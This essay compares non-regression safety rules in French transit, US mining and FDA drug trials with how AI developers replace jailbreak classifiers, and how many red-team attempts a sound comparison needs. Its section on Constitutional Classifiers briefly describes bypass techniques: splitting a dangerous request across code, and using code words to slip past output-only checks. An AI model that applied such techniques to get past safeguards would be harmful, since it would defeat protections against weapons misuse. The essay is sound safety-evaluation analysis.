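France applies an overall-level rule to trams, metros and other guided public transport. The principle is called *globalement au moins équivalent* (overall at least equivalent), or GAME, and was formerly called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good), or GAMAB. The requirement appeared in a 2003 decree and is now in Article 3 of *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017). The overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to the level that comparable systems provide. The rule covers new systems and any change to an existing one.

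STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to meet the requirement. It describes equivalence as a goal of "non-régression". Any binding technical regulations come first. A project can then follow recognized standards, compare its system with an existing one, analyze the risk of each possible accident directly, or combine these methods. For example, it can show that the sensors that detect obstructions in a vehicle's doors meet the European standard.

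A project that compares itself with an existing system must choose one that has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. This reference system must also do a similar job under similar conditions, so the reference for a metro or tram must be of the same type. The project then lists every difference between the two systems, including in operation and maintenance, and shows that the list is complete. Each difference must be assessed, and the project must fix any that would leave passengers or others less safe. It must also identify where current standards go beyond those used for the reference system, and either close each gap or justify it. For projects that need official authorization, a qualified body independent of the builder and operator evaluates the demonstration before the authorities decide whether to approve it.

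Because GAME compares new systems with current standards, it requires more than "no worse than before". A new tram line that copied a 30-year-old one exactly could fail, even if the old line had an excellent record. A fixed baseline would allow the copy no matter how much other trams had improved.

STRMTG also limits what "overall" can mean. A new tram may save lives by getting people out of their cars, but the project can't count that benefit, because that would let tram safety fall toward the level of road safety. It also can't offset a higher risk of accidents that endanger many people at once, such as derailments and fires, by reducing accidents to individuals, such as pedestrians hit by a tram. STRMTG justifies this on the grounds that large accidents are severe and the public is strongly averse to them. If hazard A were pedestrian accidents and hazard B were derailments, the fall from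 12 to 11 would not be enough. A project can still trade one safeguard for another, for example by making up for a weakness in one piece of equipment with a better design elsewhere or stricter maintenance.

According to the guide, a purely quantitative demonstration is unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many complex factors are involved, though it is acceptable for a single function. AI developers would face this difficulty too, since they would have to estimate the behavior of attackers as well as the reliability of equipment. Showing that each component is safe isn't enough either, because the components may interact badly.

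Comparison has two further limits. First, the reference system may be unsafe, and STRMTG does not accept equivalence to an unsatisfactory system as grounds for opening a new one. The two-year record gives some protection against this, but sampling error makes it weak evidence about very rare accidents. Second, there may be no suitable system to compare with. Even for trams, local traffic and street layouts vary so much that a comparison with another city may be meaningless. The problem is greater for driverless road transport, to which France has extended GAME. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) notes that where no comparable system exists, the law allows a specific safety study instead. When the technology is new enough, even a rule based on comparison therefore has to rely on an argument about the system itself.

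### From lists of safeguards to arguments

AI developers have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's early policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. In October 2024 the company made its requirements for the next level "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", stating the standard to meet instead of detailing the safeguards. It also changed some of its testing rules this way. For example, the first policy required the company to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its dangerous abilities, while the 2024 version required testing that matched the effort Anthropic expected from real adversaries. The new requirement is closer to what matters, since 1% could be far too little or more than enough, but it is harder to audit.

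OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had committed not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old and new labels measure different things, so the change isn't clearly a weakening. Under the old framework, OpenAI scored the risk that remained with safeguards in place, using capability tests it later called flawed. Under the new one, High describes what the model can do, and the safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated High could therefore be safer to release than one that scored "medium" on a poor test. The framework includes long tables of possible safeguards, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist.

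OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. The critical review found the new framework better organized and its routes to preventing misuse more sensible, but objected that it never states how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so the phrase doesn't specify what a particular capability requires. That seems right, because although OpenAI promises thresholds for individual safeguards, it can choose them for each release, and the framework doesn't fix how much risk may remain.

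A dispute in February 2026 showed that a breach can be hard to establish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". The review of the 2025 framework had already noted that it was unclear whether strong hacking ability was enough to trigger these safeguards, or whether the model also had to be able to act on its own for long periods. The two sides disagreed about whether the requirement applied at all, which has to be settled before anyone can judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

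Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, goes furthest in the move to arguments. Anthropic still uses the safety levels to describe protections for its existing models, but it found that listing the controls for future models was "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument". For known biological and chemical weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This recommendation specifies a class of attacker and a risk, and asks developers to show in writing that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

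Reviewers who are good at judging whether a safety case is adequate could still miss a loss of protection. Suppose they accept any risk below 0.1 events a year, and a developer's safeguards hold it at 0.02. A year later the developer changes the safeguards and the risk rises to 0.08. Both safety cases pass, although the risk has quadrupled. A non-regression rule has to compare the two cases, which isn't easy when both conclude that the risk is "acceptable".

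The French method of listing differences could help here. A developer would list everything that had changed since its last safety case, including the model's capabilities, and explain how each change affects the risk. Anthropic already does part of this. Each of its risk reports must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and how they affect the overall level of risk. But Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, whereas a French rail project must show that its list of differences is complete.

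## How a better safeguard replaces a worse one

A list of differences shows what a developer has changed since its last safety case. Judging whether a change was an improvement requires comparing the old safeguard with the new one, and most of that work comes before the switch.

### The steps of a replacement

The developer that wants to replace its keyword filter with a classifier should first write down what the filter is for. If its purpose is to block messages that contain listed words, only another keyword filter can do the job, but if its purpose is to keep a novice from getting instructions for a biological weapon, a classifier can do it too. The filter may also have uses that nobody planned. For example, the staff who suspend accounts may use its log to find persistent offenders, and they would lose that log if the filter were removed.

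The developer then measures what the filter contributes by running its tests with the filter on and off. In the example, the filter stopped only ten of 1,000 attempts, so a replacement has to stop at least ten that the other safeguards miss. Before testing the classifier, the developer should choose the test and set the margin, which is the largest loss of protection that still counts as "no worse". Otherwise it could pick a margin that the classifier meets after seeing the results.

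Next, the developer runs both safeguards on the same attempts and looks at where they disagree. Suppose the filter stops two of the only 20 attempts that succeed against the classifier. The classifier is still far better overall, but the developer has found a gap and can retrain the classifier on similar requests before turning the filter off.

The developer can also test the classifier on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scores every message but blocks none. This shows how many ordinary users it would block. It shows much less about attackers, who have no reason to look for ways around a classifier that isn't stopping them, so the developer still needs a red team.

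After the switch, the developer watches for new jailbreaks and restores the filter if the classifier fails. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as a single technique that works on most dangerous requests. Someone also has to keep the filter's word list current for a while, or the filter won't be worth restoring. Under a strict measure-level rule, the developer couldn't fully reverse the change, because the failed classifier would by then be on the list of required measures and would have to stay.

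Anthropic followed some of these steps in 2026, when it retired a check on the data and rewards it uses to shape its models' behavior. The check involved reviewing a representative sample for conflicts with the document that sets out how the models should behave. It found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun also found nothing. This is reasonable evidence that the check was redundant, but a check that can't detect problems would have produced the same result. Planting known faults in the sample would have shown whether the check could detect them.

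### What Anthropic's policy promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, contains two passages that work like outcome-level rules. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, several security controls, red teaming, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) and threat intelligence. The specifics may change, but Anthropic promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures".

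Under this wording, Anthropic can't drop its classifiers without a comparable replacement. But the policy doesn't define "robust", so it is unclear which attackers count or what test would settle a dispute. It is also unclear whether each new measure must be as robust as the one it replaces, or only the package as a whole. For example, replacing the bug bounty with better testing by Anthropic's own staff might strengthen the package despite the loss of the bounty. A footnote describes this part of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it is hard to base an argument on its exact wording.

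In one of those other documents, its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic promises protections "at least as rigorous as those we have in place today". That passage is dated February 2026, and Anthropic had improved its classifiers considerably by then, so the promise sets a higher floor than the first Constitutional Classifiers. If only the lower floor counted, Anthropic could give up all of that improvement and still meet its commitments.

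The roadmap also warns that Anthropic can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting. That is compatible with an outcome-level rule, which only compares how well the old and new safeguards work against the same attackers.

In the other passage, Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that changes to any safeguard it describes in its Risk Reports do not significantly increase risk. This promise covers far more safeguards and concerns the risk itself, but the wording is weaker. Anthropic writes that it "should" make the attempt, where it uses "will" for the classifiers. Because it promises only an effort, it could comply even if risk rose, and to show a breach, a critic would have to prove that it hadn't tried hard enough. "Significantly" sets a margin without giving a number. The promise also covers only "ongoing" changes, and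 the policy sets no limit on how long a temporary one may last.

Neither passage requires a test, a stated margin or a side-by-side comparison. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes, but it generally does so in the next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders may learn of a replacement months after it happened.

Tighter wording can also force a company to record what it considers an improvement as a lapse. Anthropic's 2023 policy named tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. The company later used other tests that it considered stronger. In its 2024 review, Anthropic listed this among the cases where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy, because the text could be read as requiring the company to amend the policy before changing the tests.

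A non-regression rule also doesn't require anyone to adopt a better safeguard. A separate commitment in Anthropic's current policy does a little to address this. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to do so. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

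### The first Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's classifiers are a good test of the promise because the company has published figures for several generations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then used the examples to train two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and another that checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

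They built more than one version. To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for finding one. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

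A later version was practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. However, this version covered only chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues didn't put it through the human red teaming they had used on the prototype.

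"Our initial Constitutional Classifiers" could therefore mean a heavily tested system that nobody could use, a usable one with less testing, or the classifiers that Anthropic first deployed as part of its ASL-3 protections. The last reading is the most natural, but the policy doesn't specify which system sets the floor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Attackers could scatter a dangerous request across harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a classifier that saw only the answer found nothing wrong. These tricks often make the answers worse. On a hard science test, two such attacks cut a model's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference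 worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers' first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, but it cost about 50% more than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one read only the roughly 10% of traffic that looked suspicious. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without causing wrong refusals itself, because it only passes messages on to the larger one.

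The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's, which works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Serious bypasses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
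|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious bypass here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. On these figures, the final system beats the old pair on every measure. But the test conditions changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers. They also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged some attacks that would have counted as serious bypasses. The systems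 also guarded different models, though the researchers think this matters little.

The counts are also small. At the old pair's rate, the final system would have had about 3.7 serious bypasses instead of one. If attempts were independent, a system with the old rate would still have one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the first study's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase over an unprotected model, measured on a small sample with a different set of rules. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is a fairer comparison, although the periods differ and the final figure comes from a month of shadow deployment. The compute figures also have different baselines. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the old classifiers, while the earlier 23.7% was relative to the model. If the old pair added 23.7% to the model's compute, the final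 system would add less than 1%.

Measured against the old pair of classifiers, the final system very probably meets the promise to be at least as robust. Four attacks on the old pair got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, while none did so against the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. A measure-level rule would have required Anthropic to keep the classifier that read only answers. The researchers considered keeping one as an extra layer but chose the simpler design.

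The change from the exchange classifier to the two-stage system is harder to judge. Their bypass rates were almost identical, so the claim was that the two-stage system was equivalent, with the benefit of using less than a fifth of the compute. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Unless equally skilled people attack the exchange classifier just as hard, nobody can tell whether the two-stage system was weaker or merely faced better attackers.

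A classifier that is robust in tests may also protect less well in use. One apparent universal jailbreak in the first bounty program turned out to rely on a deployment error, which let users see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A promise about how robust the classifiers are also doesn't settle how much traffic they must screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where the classifiers weren't running at all. Anthropic searched the chats afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

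### When the old safeguard was deliberately too broad

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. In August 2026 it replaced that classifier with a narrower one, which cut these handovers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Patients can now ask about lab results, and students can ask about cell biology. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content and on research with both good and harmful uses, but it published no bypass rate for either version.

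The broad classifier blocked many questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who disguises a dangerous request as one of these questions may now get an answer that the broad classifier would have blocked. Protection has therefore probably fallen a little since launch day, though it may still be well above that of the first Constitutional Classifiers. Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on which of those two levels is the baseline.

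The launch-day baseline would be a bad choice here. Anthropic used the broad classifier so that it could release the model without waiting weeks or months to develop a better classifier. A developer that could never relax a deliberately crude safeguard would have a reason to start with a weaker one. A rule could avoid this by letting developers label a safeguard as temporary when they introduce it and state what will replace it. They would then have to show that the replacement meets a standard they had set at the start, which Anthropic hasn't done publicly.

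### Automated red teaming and the bug bounty

Anthropic came closer to the full procedure with its method for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the company's February 2026 goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that matched or exceeded the combined ability of all its bug bounty participants. The method had to work on Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The criterion was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

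Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which makes 24 pairs. Anthropic reported in October that the system had beaten the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The company declared the goal met and removed it from the roadmap.

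This is an impressive result, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criterion eight months before the outcome. The comparison was also demanding, because the system had to match whoever did best on each question. But "more substantial in aggregate" is loose enough to leave the judgment to Anthropic, and the reported test covered only biological weapons, although the goal had included chemical ones.

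A bounty may also have benefits that this test didn't measure. The best answer to each question shows how far an attack can get, but not how many kinds of attack exist. A kind that people found and the machine missed would matter even if the machine scored higher on the same question. A bounty also lets people outside the company discover that a safeguard is weak. Cunningham and colleagues warned in January 2026 that relying only on synthetic tests can produce safeguards that fit a limited set of test cases, and they recommended regular human red teaming alongside those tests. The automated system is much stronger than anything they had in mind, but it could still have blind spots that its designers share.

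The result didn't end the bounty. The July 2026 policy lists bug bounties among the protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve, and the roadmap still listed them after the October update. Under the wording about changing specifics, Anthropic could probably drop the bounty if it thought the automated system was at least as good. Before doing so, it could run both for another year and count the serious jailbreaks that people found and the system missed. If there were none, the case for replacement would be strong. Even then, a small bounty would cost little compared with the harm from a missed attack.

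### Replacement under US mining law

The United States has had an outcome-level rule for mine safety since 1977. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act (30 U.S.C. 811) bars the government, which writes the health and safety standards, from issuing a new standard that reduces the protection an existing one gives miners.

The same section lets a mine's operator or the miners' representative petition the Secretary of Labor to let that mine depart from a safety standard. The Secretary may agree if the mine has another way to achieve the standard's result that will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection", or if the standard itself would make the miners in that mine less safe. Operators of coal mines with very low roofs have argued the second ground against the protective canopies required on some vehicles, which can block the driver's view.

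Coal mine ventilation shows how one safeguard can replace another. Conveyor belts carry coal out through long tunnels. Safety standards generally barred operators from using the air in those tunnels to ventilate the places where miners work, because a fire on the belt would send smoke straight to the miners. Some operators petitioned to use this air because a stronger flow dilutes explosive methane. The Mine Safety and Health Administration granted many of the petitions on the condition that the mine install sensors to detect carbon monoxide early in a fire. The sensors replaced part of the protection that came from keeping the air separate.

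In 2004 the agency turned these exceptions into a general rule, and the miners' union challenged it. The agency argued that a new standard complies with the Act if its safety benefits, taken together, at least equal those of the old one. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this "net effects" approach. Like the rule about total harm in the example with hazards A and B, it allows a new standard to make one danger worse if it reduces others enough.

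The wording on petitions is narrower, because the alternative method must achieve the result of the particular standard it replaces. A mine that offered stronger roof supports in return for weaker fire protection should therefore be refused, even if its miners would be safer overall. The exception for standards that make miners less safe means this test does not force a mine to keep a harmful measure.

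Mining law requires an operator to satisfy the government, before changing a safeguard, that protection won't fall. Anthropic's policy promises only an attempt to maintain protection, and the company reports after the change. No AI developer could honestly guarantee the same protection "at all times", because attackers adapt to a classifier, whereas methane in a mine doesn't adapt to a fan. But a developer could promise to publish a side-by-side test of the old and new safeguards before each switch, since that depends only on its own work.

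## Why "no worse than before" is hard to show, and how small losses add up

A side-by-side test gives outsiders numbers to check, but those numbers are easy to misinterpret. Suppose testers get past a safeguard in 10 of 200 attacks and past its proposed replacement in 16 of 200. The bypass rate has risen from 5% to 8%, but the difference is not significant on a standard statistical test, so the developer announces that the new safeguard is as good as the old one.

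This doesn't follow, because the result means only that chance could plausibly explain the gap. A better summary is the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) = 0.03 ± 0.048

The interval runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the new safeguard may be slightly better than the old one, or it may let through 8 more attempts in every 100, which would more than double the bypass rate.

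A test this small was also unlikely to find a problem. If the true rates are 5% and 8%, it would detect a significant difference only about 23% of the time, and a smaller test would do so even less often. So if a rule allows any change not shown to be harmful, a developer that wants its change approved has an incentive to test as little as possible.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers address this problem with non-inferiority trials. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects. The trial tests whether the loss is smaller than a chosen margin.

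An ordinary trial starts from the null hypothesis that the new drug is no better than the comparison. A non-inferiority trial starts from the null hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and researchers need evidence to reject that. In guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), C is the effect of the old drug, T is the effect of the new one and M is the margin:

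Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M

Alternative: C − T < M

Researchers choose M in advance. They can claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% confidence interval for C − T lies below M. A small trial produces a wide interval, so a lack of evidence now counts against the new drug.

For safeguards, C − T is the increase in the bypass rate. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the replacement in the example fails because its interval reaches +8. It would fail even if testers had got past each safeguard 10 times in 200, because the interval would still run from about −4 to +4.

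The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the old drug's full effect compared with a placebo, so a new drug that loses less than M1 still does some good. M2 is the largest loss that is medically acceptable, and it is usually smaller. For example, older trials suggested that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 at the low end of the confidence interval. The FDA took 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug of this type should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved it.

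A non-regression rule needs a margin like M2, because M1 would permit any replacement that was better than nothing. Someone also has to justify the size of that margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against choosing a margin just because a trial of practical size can meet it. If no feasible trial can exclude a loss that matters, the researchers should admit that they can't show what they hoped to.

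The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with another important advantage, such as better safety. This makes sense when the same patient gets the advantage and bears the loss. When an AI developer switches to a cheaper classifier, the developer gets most of the savings and other people bear the added risk, so the case for a wide margin is weaker. If a rule states no margin, as with Anthropic's promise to try not to raise risk "significantly", nobody can work out what test would be enough.

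### How many attempts a test needs

If both safeguards really have the same bypass rate p, the number of attempts needed on each one is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a replacement that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives an equally good replacement a 90% chance of passing. For a bypass rate of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is about 10,000.

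| Old bypass rate | Margin | Attempts needed on each safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 2,500 |
| 5% | 1 point | 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 525,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts. The margins in the second and last rows are both a fifth of the old rate, but the last row requires over 50 times as many attempts. Good safeguards are harder to compare than poor ones because testers see so few failures. Ruling out a one-fifth increase at the bypass rate Cunningham and colleagues found for their exchange classifier and two-stage system would take nearly 60 million attempts on each, more than a hundred times as many as either faced.

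Testers can save a lot of work by running the same attempts against both safeguards. What matters then is d, the share of attempts on which the two safeguards give different results, and the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × d / M²

If the safeguards disagree on 2% of attempts, a 1-point margin needs only about 2,100 attempts. Automated attacks also make large numbers affordable.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person usually aren't, because someone who finds a trick will use it again. Suppose 100 testers make 100 attempts each, and the results of any one tester's attempts have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction for grouped data divides the number of attempts by 1 + 99 × 0.1, so these 10,000 attempts provide about as much information as 920 independent ones. Large improvements are much easier to show. When the developer in the earlier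 example replaced its keyword filter with a classifier, successful attempts fell from 300 to 20 per 1,000, and the conclusion would have been the same with any reasonable margin.

### Attackers who adapt

Even 10,000 independent attempts show little if they are the wrong attempts. A clinical trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size. Without it, an ordinary trial will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but a non-inferiority trial may succeed, because two drugs look alike when the trial can't tell them apart. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) points out that the result of a non-inferiority trial contains no internal check of assay sensitivity.

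Careless work therefore tends to make the new drug look no worse than the existing one. Vague entry criteria, poor measurement and patients who don't take their medicine can all shrink the difference between the two groups. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A safeguard test could go wrong in the same way if a configuration error sent some attacks meant for the new classifier to the old one.

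A weak red team causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the testers can't get past either safeguard, both bypass rates are zero, whether the safeguards are equally strong or one has a serious flaw that nobody tested. The cheap classifier in the earlier example passed its test because the testers put each dangerous request in a single message.

The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with three groups the best design scientifically: one group gets the new drug, one the old drug and one a placebo. If the old drug fails to beat the placebo, something is wrong with the trial. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical, but an AI developer can attack a copy of its model with the safeguard switched off without harming anyone. Developers should do this routinely, though it would not have revealed the problem with the test of the cheap classifier. Those testers succeeded far more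 often without any classifier than with one, so they could detect the loss of a whole safeguard, but they missed the loss of one of its abilities. A stricter check would include a version of the safeguard that the developer had secretly weakened in some realistic way, to see whether the testers noticed.

Non-inferiority trials also depend on constancy, the assumption that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the trials that established its effect. This assumption can fail even if the drug hasn't changed. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the hypothetical example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six. If researchers measured the old vaccine over two months and then compared a new one with it over six, they would overestimate the old vaccine's protection in the new trial. A new vaccine that matched it would then seem more effective than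 it was.

A safeguard's effectiveness is almost certain not to stay constant, because attackers learn. A classifier that stopped 95% of attempts at launch may stop far fewer a year later, after people have shared ways around it. A replacement that only matches the old classifier's current performance may then protect much less than the old one did at launch. The comparison can also unfairly favor the replacement. Known jailbreaks are the ones that worked on the old classifier, so testing with them will make almost any different classifier look good until attackers have had time to study it. It is fairer to give equally skilled people the same amount of time to attack each safeguard afresh than to run one fixed list of attempts against both, though the fixed list takes less work.

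### How small losses add up

With a margin, the outcome-level rule becomes

P(New, T) ≥ P(Old, T) − M

The margin M allows small losses to add up. Each change makes New the next Old, so after k changes the total loss can reach k × M while every step complies with the rule. Without the margin, each safeguard in a series would have to be at least as good as the one before, so the last would be at least as good as the first.

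Ten replacements that each add 1 percentage point to the bypass rate take it from 5% to 15%. If each one instead raises risk by 10%, ten of them compound to multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A developer could make ten replacements quickly, since Cunningham and colleagues alone compared four designs.

These are close to the worst cases that the rule would allow. A well-run test with a 1-point margin rejects a replacement that is a full point worse 97.5% of the time, so ten in a row would almost never pass. But a replacement that is half a point worse has about a 35% chance of passing a test with 10,000 attempts on each safeguard, and about an 89% chance with 40,000 attempts on each, because the larger test can show more reliably that the loss is under a point. Ten such replacements would double the bypass rate from 5% to 10%.

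More testing therefore protects against losses larger than the margin but can make smaller losses more likely to pass. The FDA guidance includes a hypothetical trial in which the new drug is clearly worse than the old one and still meets the standard. That is acceptable once if the margin was reasonable, but losses can add up if the worse drug becomes the comparison for the next trial.

### What researchers found about biocreep

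Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "biocreep". *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 drug trials to find out when it happens. The first trial in each series compared an effective drug with a placebo. The other ten were non-inferiority trials, in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. The study ran each series 1,000 times under many conditions and counted how often an ineffective drug was approved.

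Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next. Under most of these conditions, fewer than 2% of trial series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The rate was 6% in the worst case, where trials were small and new drugs were typically much weaker than the first.

The researchers then dropped the constancy assumption and supposed that all the drugs worked only in certain patients, whose share fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. An ineffective drug was now approved in up to 16.3% of series. Larger trials helped less than before. The worst case was still 10.2% when each trial continued until 500 patients had suffered the event that the drug was supposed to prevent. When the estimated effect of the old drug was also treated as exact, the worst case rose to 48%.

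The setup with a shrinking share of patients resembles what happens when attackers learn a trick that works on a family of classifiers. Each new classifier in the family stops a smaller share of attackers, but comparing it with the previous one doesn't reveal the decline because both have the same weakness.

The choice of new drugs also mattered greatly. In one set of conditions, no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug when the new drugs came from a fixed pool, but 23% did when each new drug was likely to be slightly weaker than the current standard, even with the correct analysis. The second case is closer to a developer that repeatedly trims its latest classifier to save money.

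The simulations included a protection against accumulating losses that a moving baseline for safeguards would lack. Everson-Stewart and Emerson generally compared each new drug with the approved drug that seemed most effective, so a drug that passed but looked slightly worse didn't become the next standard. Under a moving baseline, a developer's replacement classifier becomes the new standard even if it did slightly worse in the test.

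Evidence from real trials is mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, gathered results from 63 registered trials conducted between 2000 and 2007. To their surprise, the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones, and they concluded that biocreep was not imminent overall.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), a later study of 174 trials, suggests that this had little to do with strict margins. Where the outcome was simply success or failure, the median margin was 10 percentage points. The study then assumed that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the existing ones. Under that assumption, passing the median trial lowered the chance that a treatment was worse only to 56%.

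If this is right, drift depends mostly on which changes people propose. Drug companies usually hope that a new drug will be at least as good as the old one. Similarly, when a developer replaces a classifier because attackers have beaten it, the replacements will probably be better on average. When the motive is to cut computing costs, a typical replacement is more likely to be slightly worse, and a generous margin will let many such replacements through.

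### Hip implants and "substantial equivalence"

Since 1976, the United States has let many medical devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones. Under a process named after section 510(k) of the governing law, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

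At first the predicates were devices sold before 1976. A 1990 law also allowed comparison with devices that reached the market later, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A device could then qualify by resembling one that had qualified the same way, so the baseline could move with each new product.

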